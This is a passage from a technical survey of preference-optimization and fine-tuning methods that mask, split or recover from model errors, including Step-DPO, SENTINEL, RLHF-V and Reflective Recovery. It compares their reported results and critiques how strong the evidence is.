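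These numbers are invented, but real ones give similar results. With the rates from Ji and colleagues' English answers ($a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.41$), full recovery gains 0.13 and prevention gains 0.29. Both gains are probably too high because those rates mix answers from two very different models. If an error were only a sign of a hard question and did not harm later text, full recovery in this sense would gain nothing, but prevention would still gain 0.20 from Sentence 2 alone.

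Recovery matters more in long answers. If the error lowers the accuracy of $n$ later sentences from 80% to 50%, full recovery gains $0.09n$ and prevention gains $0.2 + 0.06n$, so recovery gains more when at least seven sentences follow the error. A calculation in which every step uses the previous one could easily be that long, but Llama's answers to the Mask-DPO test questions averaged about five sentences before training.

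Mask-DPO trains both $p$ and $b$. Every pair penalizes a first error, which lowers $p$. Only some pairs also include a sentence after a false one in the loss, which raises $b$. By contrast, *Reflective Recovery* (2026) masks the failed beginning of a solution and trains only on the successful continuation, so it directly targets $b$.

Counting true sentences also ignores the purpose of a retraction, which is to warn readers that an answer is wrong. Under silent recovery, 30% of answers give readers a wrong birth year with no warning. If the model retracted wrong years as reliably as Yang and Jia's fine-tuned Llama did on their first dataset, fewer than 5% of answers would do so. But the fine-tuned Llama also retracted roughly a quarter of its correct answers, assuming half the test answers were correct. At that rate, about 17% of all the biographies would give the right year and then retract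 it.

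## Preference pairs that split at the first error

To prevent a first error, training has to act at the point where the model makes it. Several methods do this with pairs of responses that share a correct opening and differ only in the next sentence or step. For Lena Tarvik, the shared opening could be "Lena Tarvik was a marine chemist", the chosen sentence "She was born in 1951" and the rejected one "She was born in 1948". Mask-DPO only drops the wrong year from a chosen answer, whereas this pair also supplies the correct sentence at the same point.

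### Why the shared prefix cancels

Let $A_c$ be the summed log-ratios of the shared prefix, and let $A_w$ and $A_l$ be those of the chosen and rejected sentences that follow it. The margin is

$$m = \beta(A_c + A_w) - \beta(A_c + A_l) = \beta(A_w - A_l)$$

The shared prefix cancels whether it is true or false, just as the shared openings of reasoning chains do, so masking it changes neither the loss nor the update. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, mask it anyway to save computation and avoid rounding errors.

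Masking prefixes that differ changes the objective. Suppose the chosen answer opens by calling Tarvik a marine chemist, with a log-ratio of 0.2, and the rejected one opens by calling her a botanist, with a log-ratio of −0.3. With $\beta = 1$, the openings add 0.5 to the margin. Masking both openings removes that 0.5, which makes the update on the remaining sentences larger. It also stops the loss from training the model toward "marine chemist" and away from "botanist". The remaining sentences follow different openings, so the pair no longer compares two continuations of the same text.

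A shared prefix also avoids a problem with the masked loss. The value before the split is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference in the sum of reward and later value. In the earlier invented numbers for the Tarvik biography, the right year has an advantage of 0.2 and the wrong year −1.1. The difference of 1.3 includes 1 for the truth of the sentence and 0.3 for the harm the wrong year does to later text, and a mask on the wrong year discards both.

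The way the pairs are ranked determines whether training accounts for the 0.3. *GPO* (2025), which trains models on the critical steps of a solution, assumes that both next steps come from the reference model and that their advantages determine the ranking. It proves that DPO then has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. If the pairs are ranked only by whether the sentence is true, the ranking doesn't reflect the later harm.

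### Correct and incorrect steps in maths

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to train models on maths problems. They argue that most wrong solutions begin correctly, so DPO on whole solutions lowers the probability of many good steps along with the bad one.

Each pair starts from a model's solution, written in numbered steps, that reached a wrong final answer. GPT-4 or a person found the first wrong step, which became the rejected step. The model then wrote new continuations from the correct steps before it, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the chosen step. This produced about 10,000 pairs. In one pair, the shared steps correctly reduce the problem to finding the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12 and gets the right remainder, 3.

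The chosen step has to lead to a right answer, so its label depends partly on what comes after it. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this dependence to every step in its own version of Step-DPO. It uses an automatic reward model whose labels reflect whether completions sampled from each step onward reach the right answer. A step can then lose credit because it makes later steps harder, even if nothing in it is false.

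Some errors can't be turned into a pair. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled solutions from the last valid point before a failure. Some failures had a successful alternative, but others persisted in every continuation, so the model produced no correct step to use as the preferred one. Similarly, if the model gives 1948 in every sample, it will never supply the sentence with 1951.

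Step-DPO's gains over DPO were modest. With 5,000 pairs, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.0% with DPO and to 55.8% with Step-DPO. A 72-billion-parameter model rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and to 64.1% with Step-DPO. The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The smaller model's difference could easily be chance, and the larger model's is better evidence. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps in place of the model itself, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.1%. Lai and colleagues take this as a reason to use on-policy data, but the 0.7-point difference is only about one standard error.

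### Building image descriptions one sentence at a time

The most informative experiments on the shared prefix come from models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. Peng and colleagues developed a method called SENTINEL to reduce this, which builds its training pairs in four steps:

1. The model samples several candidates for the next sentence of a description, given the image and the description so far.
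2. A parser lists the objects in each candidate, and two object detectors look for them in the image. An object counts as hallucinated if neither detector finds it and as present if both do. SENTINEL ignores objects on which they disagree.
3. A candidate with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected sentence. One with only present objects becomes the chosen sentence, as long as it also mentions something already in the description.
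4. A clean sentence joins the description, and the process starts again from the longer context.

About 4,000 images gave 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, without any labeling by hand. The second detector seems worth having. In a separate comparison, 12–14% of the trained model's descriptions contained a hallucinated object with either detector alone, compared with 6.6% with both.

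Before training anything, Peng and colleagues tested whether early errors make later sentences worse. At the second sentence of a description, they sampled five candidates, picked one in which a detector found no hallucinated object, and let the model continue. The later sentences had fewer hallucinated objects than when the model wrote its most likely second sentence. The images were no easier, so this is evidence that early errors contribute to later ones, although a sentence without hallucinated objects may also differ in other ways, such as mentioning fewer objects. Applying the same selection at every sentence, still without training, reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 33.5%.

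### Clean, ordinary and hallucinated contexts

The key comparison changes only how the fourth step extends the context. SENTINEL normally adds a clean sentence. In the "ordinary" condition, it adds the model's most likely sentence, and in the "hallucinated" condition, it adds a sentence with a hallucinated object. The first two columns of results come from the benchmark Object HalBench, and the last comes from another benchmark, AMBER.

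| Contexts used in training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% | 27.9% | 35.5% |
| Clean | 4.3% | 2.6% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 8.6% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| Hallucinated | 14.3% | 7.1% | 18.6% |

The context cancels out of the loss in all three conditions, so it has no gradient of its own. Its content still matters, since the hallucination rate on the first benchmark is more than three times as high with hallucinated contexts as with clean ones.

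However, changing the context also changes the chosen and rejected sentences, because the model samples its candidates from the context. With hallucinated contexts, many of these sentences are ones the model writes after an error. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of conditioning on an error from the effect of training on different sentences.

Clean contexts probably work best because they resemble the contexts at test time, when a trained model rarely hallucinates and so mostly continues from clean text. All three conditions start from an empty context, so even the condition with hallucinated contexts includes pairs that penalize an error in the first sentence. This may be why it still reduced the number of descriptions with hallucinations by almost three-quarters.

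The test graded descriptions that the model wrote from the beginning. It did not measure how well the model continues after an error, which training on hallucinated contexts might have improved.

The gap between clean and ordinary contexts is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. Peng and colleagues rated language quality on 300 descriptions from Object HalBench. If the hallucination rates also come from 300 descriptions, they correspond to about 13, 26 and 43 descriptions. On AMBER, clean and ordinary contexts differ by only one point.

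Extending the context at all seems to matter little. In another version, the researchers made pairs only at the first hallucination in a description, without building longer contexts from it. With the same number of pairs, the rate was 5.3%, so most of the benefit came from correcting first errors.

Peng and colleagues use the context comparison to criticize Mask-DPO for masking text without fully considering how it affects learning. The concern is reasonable, but they did not run Mask-DPO. Mask-DPO's answers are complete samples from the model, so its contexts are closest to the ordinary ones, but its chosen and rejected sentences usually follow different prefixes. The task also differs, because a model can check the image again for a dog, whereas a model that hasn't learned Tarvik's birth year has nothing to check.

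The context comparison used only LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The full method also worked on other vision-language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 15.0% to 4.7%.

### Whole descriptions and rewritten sentences

Whole-response DPO on 8,600 pairs of complete descriptions left 10.1% of descriptions with a hallucination, compared with 4.3% for SENTINEL. In these pairs, the chosen description had no hallucinations and the rejected one had a hallucination in every sentence. The training data therefore differed as well as the loss, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shared prefix. Splitting pairs at a sentence also doesn't guarantee a better result, since SENTINEL with hallucinated contexts left 14.3% of descriptions with a hallucination, more than whole-response DPO.

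To test whether style matters, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the chosen and rejected sentences while keeping their content. With the reworded sentences, the hallucination rate was 4.8% instead of 4.3%, a difference of one or two descriptions out of 300. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, fell from 32.6 to 31.3, close to the untrained model's 31.1. Rewording barely affected hallucinations, but it may reduce general ability somewhat.

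By contrast, Mask-DPO lost 18 points when another model wrote its training answers. The other model supplied both the style and the content, including the errors in the rejected answers. The two results come from different tasks, but together they suggest that training a model on its own errors matters more than training it on its own wording.

Descriptions were at least as detailed after SENTINEL training as before, so the model did not avoid errors by being vaguer. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated their level of detail at 8.21 out of 10 before training and 8.32 after.

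### Corrections within a complete response

The earlier *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs that continue after the first error. People corrected the hallucinated parts of image descriptions and other answers. The original answer served as the rejected response, and the corrected copy as the chosen one. The dataset has about 1,400 pairs, with an average of 2.65 corrections in 64 words.

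Their loss gives corrected segments five times the weight of unchanged text. It replaces the sum of log-ratios in each response with a weighted average:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{\sum_{\text{unchanged}} a_t + 5\sum_{\text{corrected}} a_t}{n_{\text{unchanged}} + 5\,n_{\text{corrected}}}$$

Here $n$ counts tokens, and in the rejected response "corrected" refers to the original wording of those segments. The shared opening no longer cancels exactly, because each response is divided by its own weighted length, but the remainder is small. Suppose the responses share 60 tokens, and a correction of 4 tokens replaces an error of 6. The weighted lengths are 80 and 90, so a token in the shared opening has a net weight of $1/80 - 1/90 \approx 0.0014$. A token in the correction has a weight of $5/80 \approx 0.063$, about 45 times as much.

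The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination on two tests that people graded.

| Training | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on visual questions only | 65.1% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then weighted DPO on the corrections | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning and the corrected pairs. The extra weight accounts for only three answers out of 146 on the first test and two out of 96 on the second, and the tests share questions. On Object HalBench, the full method reduced the share of descriptions with hallucinations from 50.5% to 12.2%. SENTINEL's rate was still 39.0% with 2,000 pairs, and it needed more to reach a comparable result. Human corrections may reduce hallucinations more per pair, but the two methods also used different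 models and training schedules.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed even less of the response. They trained a model that checks the facts in a long text by listing its claims, searching for evidence and judging each claim supported or unsupported. They took cases where the model had found enough evidence but reached the wrong verdict. The chosen response is a copy of the model's output with only the wrong verdicts corrected, so both responses contain the same searches and evidence. Of the 794 pairs, 405 correct a verdict of "supported" and 389 correct a verdict of "unsupported", so the model can't improve simply by calling everything unsupported.

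Fodeh and colleagues make similar pairs in the opposite direction, for example by replacing one label in a correct record with a plausible wrong one.

EAVer's loss mask keeps only the words that state a verdict. Zheng and colleagues explain that identical tokens cancel even without the mask, but this holds only up to the first corrected verdict. With about 20 claims per response, a lot of text can follow that verdict. The mask affects the loss there by excluding later searches and notes. It still includes later verdicts that are the same in both responses, and these don't necessarily cancel.

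After this training, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B accepted 34.16% of unsupported claims, down from 38.51%. Its macro-F1, a score that weights both kinds of verdict equally, rose from 71.77 to 72.31. The other two models tested also accepted a smaller share of unsupported claims. These results compare each model before and after training, so they don't isolate the mask's effect.

### What remains untrained after an error

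Step-DPO and the normal form of SENTINEL never train the model to continue from an error, because their prefixes are correct and each pair ends with the sentence or step that contains the error. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) points out that Step-DPO optimizes only the first incorrect step, and uses rewards for all steps instead. If a model trained on split pairs still writes "1948", what it writes next depends on what it learned earlier and on side effects of the new training.

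How much this matters depends on how often errors still happen. After SENTINEL, only 4.3% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object, so better recovery could improve few of them. There is more to gain in maths, where the 72-billion-parameter model that Lai and colleagues trained on their full dataset still failed 35.3% of the MATH problems. Many of those solutions probably continued for several steps after the first mistake.

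RLHF-V and EAVer do include text after errors, but they don't systematically teach recovery. In RLHF-V, the unchanged words after an error are part of the rejected response, so their own gradient lowers their probability in that context, and the pair contains no better continuation of the error. EAVer has a more useful side effect because the model states each verdict twice, once when it judges the claim and again in a final list. In the rejected response, training lowers the probability of repeating a wrong verdict in the list. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the model becomes more likely to reverse its mistake, though without acknowledging it.

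The shared prefix doesn't have to be correct. Both responses could begin with the false sentence "She was born in 1948", after which the chosen response corrects it and the rejected one continues with "She turned 32 in 1980". The false sentence would cancel just as a true one does, and the pair would teach the model to recover from the error. *Reflective Recovery* also starts from failed beginnings, but trains on successful continuations without a rejected alternative.

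SENTINEL's hallucinated contexts come close to such pairs, but its labels would discourage retractions. If a description has mentioned a dog that isn't there, a good next sentence might be "There is actually no dog in the picture". The parser would probably list "dog" as an object, neither detector would find one, and SENTINEL would label the correction a hallucination.

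## Training recovery from failed beginnings

Preference pairs that split at the first error do not train the model on what to write after it. To teach this, several newer methods take the beginning of a solution that ended in a wrong answer, keep it in the context but exclude it from the loss, and train on a continuation that reaches the right answer. Models trained this way have mostly become more accurate, even though SENTINEL worked less well when its training contexts contained hallucinated objects.

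### Cutting a failed solution in half

In *Reflective Recovery*, a model attempts each of 3,000 hard maths problems eight times, and a program compares its final answers with the known ones. The researchers cut each failed solution at its midpoint, sample five new continuations from there, and keep those that end in the right answer. For a problem $x$, a failed beginning $s$ and an accepted continuation $c$, the loss is

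$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(c_j \mid x, s, c_{<j})$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning with a loss mask on $s$. It uses no rejected response and no reference model.

The models were 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that already reasoned at length before answering. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal number (6,000) of correct solutions that the models had written from scratch. The table gives accuracy on two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions.

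| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary correct solutions | Recovery data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B, Minerva | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 66.6% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 14B, Minerva | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

Both models also scored higher with recovery data on the four other tests, but the differences are small. On AIME 2025, the 2.8-point difference is less than one problem out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

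Changing the amount of training data moved the scores more than that. These are the 7B model's results on AIME 2025 with larger datasets:

| Training data | 8,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct solutions | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Recovery data, first round only | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Recovery data, both rounds | 37.7% | 43.3% |

*Reflective Recovery* describes the drop in the first row as a collapse that recovery data avoids, but performance dropped even more with the first round of recovery data. Performance kept improving only with the mixture that included a second round, which came from problems where the first attempt at recovery had failed. The ordinary solutions were not supplemented with harder examples in this way, so difficulty could explain the advantage at 10,000 examples as well as recovery does.

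Problem difficulty may also affect the main comparison. All recovery examples come from problems that the model failed at least once, while ordinary correct solutions can also come from problems it always solves. The two datasets match in size, but the recovery data probably contains more hard problems.

Nobody checked whether the first half of a failed solution contained an error. If the model went wrong only in the second half, a correct continuation is just the rest of a correct solution, with no error to recover from. The sampling favours such cases. If a share $v$ of the continuations from a beginning reach the right answer, five attempts produce $5v$ training examples on average. A beginning with $v = 0.8$, which probably has no serious error, therefore contributes four examples on average, while one with $v = 0.1$ contributes half an example.

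Some evidence suggests that the model learned to correct itself. On AIME 2024, the model trained on 8,000 recovery examples wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, while the model trained on ordinary solutions wrote them 60 and 29 times. Both used phrases such as "let me verify" about equally often. These counts don't show whether the model was wrong when it said so, and the models always started their answers from scratch. Like the tests of Mask-DPO, these tests can't distinguish better recovery from fewer errors.

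### Failed beginnings and reinforcement learning

A more direct test comes from *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to keep a model learning from problems it nearly always solves. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them are right. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, 16 attempts will all be right in 44% of cases.

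Their solution is to start the model from the beginning of one of its rare wrong answers. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 2,147 problems from the MATH training set that the model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut one wrong answer at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and estimated how often the model recovered from each. They then chose the beginning with a success rate closest to 50%, because an even mix of right and wrong answers gives GRPO the most contrast. The beginning goes into the prompt, so the loss covers only the continuation. Unlike *Reflective Recovery*, this method also lowers the probability of continuations that fail.

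Training the model to recover from failed beginnings raised its average accuracy over five sets of competition problems from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the failed beginnings gave 40.7%, so the choice of problems can't explain the gain. However, training on an equal number of new problems that the model solved about half the time gave 44.0%. Most of the improvement may come from practising at a useful level of difficulty, which failed beginnings also provide.

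Where the wrong answers were cut made little difference. Cutting each one at its midpoint, without estimating any success rates, gave 44.3%. A second round of training on fresh failures from the trained model raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%, while further training on the old failures did not improve it. DAgger similarly collects new data after each round.

Kim and colleagues then measured recovery directly, using 131 problems that all the models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each problem, they cut one of the model's own wrong answers at various lengths and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. They did the same with right answers to see whether training on failures had made the model abandon good beginnings. The table gives accuracy when the beginning was 30% of the original answer.

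| Training | No beginning | Beginning of a wrong answer | Beginning of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Nearly solved problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings, chosen length | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed beginnings, cut at the midpoint | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The model trained on problems of medium difficulty is the most informative comparison for the models trained on failed beginnings, because its overall accuracy is almost the same as theirs. After a wrong beginning, it scored 36.2%, while they scored 46.9% and 49.6%. After a right beginning, the order reversed. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for beginnings of every length, although longer wrong beginnings lowered accuracy for all five models. They call the lower accuracy after right beginnings a mild trade-off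 of training on failed ones.

If a model completes its own beginnings, its accuracy averaged over all of them should be close to its usual accuracy. With that average fixed, a model that does better after the beginnings of wrong answers must do worse after the beginnings of right ones. The first 30% of an answer had less effect on the result in the two models trained on failed beginnings. Their accuracy was about 19 and 16 points higher after right beginnings than after wrong ones, compared with 36 points for the medium-difficulty model.

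Better recovery would narrow this difference, but so would making mistakes later in the answer. If a model usually goes wrong in the second half, the first 30% of a wrong answer often contains no mistakes. Each model continued from its own answers, so the results fit either explanation. Giving all the models the same wrong beginnings would separate the two.

### A recovery cue before the continuation

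A short hint can come between the failed text and the continuation. *MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such hints to train models to answer questions about medical images. GPT-5.6-sol reads each failed attempt without seeing the reference answer and looks for the first error that matters. It keeps the steps before the error and writes a hint, which may ask the model to look at a region of the image again but must not reveal the finding. The hint becomes part of the model's unfinished response, and the model continues from there. A continuation has to reach the right answer and pass several other checks to enter the training data.

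Unlike the other methods, this one cuts out the error and applies the loss to the whole response, including the good beginning and the cue. In the Tarvik example, the response would keep "Lena Tarvik was a marine chemist", drop "She was born in 1948", and continue with a reminder to check her dates. The model learns to add a check after correct text, which might prevent an error, but it gets no practice at retracting one. The beginning is correct only if the cut is in the right place. Human reviewers judged 84.5% of the cuts in a sample to be valid, so some of the unmasked beginnings may still contain errors.

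The wording of the cue made a large difference. Before training, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 65.57% on seven medical tests. The table shows its accuracy after one round with different kinds of repair.

| Repair | Failed attempts repaired | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite from the start, no hint | 36.7% | 61.16% |
| Rewrite from the start, specific hint | 57.8% | 63.20% |
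| Keep the good beginning, generic cue | 64.5% | 64.20% |
| Keep the good beginning, specific cue | 71.8% | 67.22% |

Only the last version improved on the untrained model. Its accuracy varied by about 0.3 points over three training runs, so its 3-point advantage over a generic cue is unlikely to be due to chance. But a specific cue contains a diagnosis from a much stronger model, which may be why the continuation is better. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test a continuation without a cue, so the benefit of having a cue at all is unknown.

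They also found that the easiest attempts to repair are not the best to learn from. Training on the 8,000 questions with the longest failed attempts gave 66.78%, compared with 64.35% for 8,000 random questions, even though repairs of the long attempts succeeded less often. This adds to the concern about sampling in *Reflective Recovery*, which collects the most examples where recovery is easiest. MedEvo excludes some easy cases by keeping a repair only if the model, without the hint, still assigns a higher per-token likelihood to its original wrong continuation than to the repair.

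### Whether errors need a mask

*Reflective Recovery* masks failed beginnings so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them, but does not test training without the mask. The best test of the mask's effect is the inserted-error experiment by Ye and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on maths solutions with and without a mask on the wrong steps. Training on error-free solutions gave an average of 91.8% over all their tests.

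| Probability of an inserted error | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

The mask made no real difference, partly because the errors were random. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples show a wrong one. Each correct option then appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely step still picks a correct one.

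The mask did matter in light fine-tuning of a model that had learned from error-free solutions. With the fewest added parameters, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2% without a mask but only to 90.5% with one. The gap narrowed to about one percentage point with the most added parameters and vanished in full fine-tuning. Perhaps a small update can teach the model to make the errors but not to correct them. If so, masking is a sensible precaution in light fine-tuning, though it was unnecessary in training from scratch.

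Masking an error can't make up for bad text after it. Ye and colleagues also tried an easier way to make errors, copying a later step of the same solution to an earlier position and following it with the "go back" marker. At an insertion probability of 10%, this worked at least as well as real errors, with an average accuracy of 95.5% without a mask and 95.3% with one. At 50%, accuracy fell to 74.6% without a mask and 73.1% with one. Some of the copied steps would have been valid where they appeared, so the model was learning to retract correct steps. The mask didn't prevent this because it covered the copied step but left the marker that retracted it in the loss.

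### Failed actions in agent training

Developers now commonly mask errors when they fine-tune models on recorded solutions. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer and trains on the critique and revision that follow. For agents, developers usually mask actions that failed, such as a command with an invalid argument. The recording often comes from a stronger model that made the mistake, read the error message and tried again.

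In *SWE-Mirror*, Wang, Zan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of handling failed actions in recordings of Claude models fixing software bugs: training on every action, deleting the failed turns, and masking the failed actions from the loss while keeping them in the context. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on different amounts of data and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Masking gave the best results for both models at every amount of data, and its lead grew with more data. With 4,096 recordings, the larger model solved 35.6% of the issues, up from 6.2% before training.

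This is the clearest evidence that a loss mask can be better than deletion. Wang, Zan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the models learning how to recover. This is plausible, because deletion removes the mistake that the next action responds to. But they measured only how many issues the models solved, not how often the models recovered from a failed action.

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared masking with training on every action. Masking raised the share of solved issues from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one. When the tasks were not ordered by difficulty during training, the gains were 2.4 and 3.0 points. A gain of 2 points is ten issues, so each comparison is weak evidence alone, but masking helped in all four.

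Developers disagree about which failures to mask. *Let It Flow* (2025) sets the loss to zero on any turn that causes an error when a tool runs. Tao and colleagues make an exception for errors from running tests or reproducing a bug. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents to design hardware, masks malformed tool calls but keeps the loss on turns that lead to compiler or simulation failures, so that the model learns to diagnose those failures and recover.

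That reason isn't quite convincing, since the diagnosis comes in the next turn, which stays in the loss either way. A better reason is that a failed test is often a normal part of the work, whereas an invalid argument contains nothing worth imitating. For example, a programmer who reproduces a bug wants the test to fail, and a first draft that doesn't compile may still be reasonable.

When an agent's action fails, the context also usually contains feedback from the environment, such as an error message after an invalid command. A model writing a biography gets no such signal after a false sentence like "She was born in 1948", so it has to notice the mistake by itself. Gains from masking failed actions may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of masking false sentences.

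### Why false contexts hurt SENTINEL

The apparent conflict with SENTINEL may come from the methods' different criteria for a good continuation. *Reflective Recovery* uses a verifier that accepts a continuation only if the whole solution ends in the right answer. SENTINEL checks only whether the next sentence mentions objects that are in the image.

Suppose the question is how old Lena Tarvik turned in 1980, and a failed beginning says that she was born in 1948. The verifier accepts only 29, so a continuation that calculates with 1948 fails, and one that corrects the year to 1951 passes. With a sentence label, "She studied how seawater absorbs carbon dioxide" also passes, although it leaves the error in place. The sentence label measures only the reward for the next sentence, while the verifier measures the result of the complete response. Training on continuations that the verifier accepts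 should therefore teach the model to correct an error, while training on those that pass the sentence label should teach it to continue without correcting the error.

Even the verifier doesn't require an explicit correction, since the continuation could switch to 1951 without comment and arrive at 29. The verifier also accepts answers that are correct by luck and solutions in which the early error didn't affect the result. A biography has no final answer to check, so a similar method would need a grader that scores all the text after the error, including whether that text retracts the false year.

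No experiment has tested this explanation, and there are several others:

- Baseline: SENTINEL with hallucinated contexts still produced far fewer hallucinations than the untrained model. It did badly only in comparison with clean contexts. Neither *Reflective Recovery* nor Kim and colleagues compared failed beginnings with correct ones of the same length, so the results may not conflict at all.
- Task: after SENTINEL training, few image descriptions contain an error to recover from. On AIME 2025, the 7B model failed 70% of the time before training, so recovery could help much more often.
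- Model: size alone is a poor explanation, since SENTINEL's context comparison and one of the recovery experiments both used models with 7 billion parameters. But the maths models had already learned to reason at length and reconsider, and SENTINEL's model had not.
- Loss: SENTINEL uses a preference loss, which also lowers the probability of a rejected sentence after the false context. *Reflective Recovery* only raises the probability of good continuations. The reinforcement learning by Kim and colleagues penalizes failed continuations and still improved accuracy, so penalties in themselves are probably not the problem.

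An experiment could separate the verifier explanation from most of these by keeping the model, task and loss the same. Researchers could take maths solutions with a known first wrong step, cut each one just before or just after that step, and select continuations by whether the next step is valid or by whether the final answer is right. If the verifier explanation is correct, starting after the error should do more harm when continuations are selected only by the next step. The test should include both problems solved from the start and a common set of wrong beginnings, since SENTINEL's experiment covered only the former.

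## Token-level DPO variants compared

To mask an error or train a model to recover from it, someone first has to find the error. A larger family of DPO variants avoids this by estimating which tokens matter to the preference, without checking whether anything in the response is true. Most of them multiply each log-ratio in the margin by a weight $c_t$:

$$m = \beta\Big(\sum_t c_t^{w} a_t^{w} - \sum_t c_t^{l} a_t^{l}\Big)$$

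Plain DPO gives every token a weight of 1. A hard method uses only 0 and 1, as a loss mask does, while a soft method allows other values. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps 30% of the tokens and drops the rest. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises some weights above 1 and lowers others.

The methods differ in where their weights come from. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas et al., 2024) trains a small network to set them. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) bases them on which words a model attends to when it compares the two responses. *HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni et al., 2026) lets the developer choose a weight for each part of the response.

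| Method | Where the weights come from | Responses affected | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | No weights, but an added divergence term at every position | Both | Neither |
| SePO | Log-ratios of a separate DPO model | Both | Hard |
| TGDPO | Log-ratios of a separate DPO model | Both | Soft |
| TIS-DPO | The gap between two models with opposite preferences | Both | Soft |
| SparsePO | A small network trained alongside the model | Both | Soft, with many zeros |
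| D2PO | Position, with earlier tokens counting more | Both | Soft |
| OTPO | Distances between the tokens' hidden states | Both | Soft |
| Se-DPO | The model's current log-ratios and the reference model's uncertainty | Both | Soft |
| GAW-PO | Overlap between the gradients of rejected and chosen text | Rejected only | Soft |
| AttentionPO | The reference model's attention as it judges the pair | Both | Soft |
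| HiPO | The developer's choice for each segment | Both | Soft, or hard if some weights are zero |
| Frequency mask | How often a token occurs in the training data | Both | Hard |

In all of these methods, a token with zero weight still conditions later tokens. Mask-DPO also fits the common form, with weights of zero or one that depend on whether a sentence is true. None of the methods in the table uses factuality labels.

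### Weights from a model trained with DPO

SePO, the method of Yang and colleagues, begins by training a separate and often much smaller model with ordinary DPO. A token's score is its log-ratio under that model:

$$s_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the chosen response, SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores. In the rejected response, it keeps the 30% with the lowest. If $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the two sets of kept tokens, $n_w$ and $n_l$ their sizes, and $\gamma$ a scaling constant, the margin is

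$$m_{\text{SePO}} = \frac{\gamma}{n_w}\sum_{t \in K_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \frac{\gamma}{n_l}\sum_{t \in K_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{SePO}})$. Besides the mask, this changes DPO in two ways. It drops the reference model from the final training stage, and it averages over tokens where DPO adds them up.

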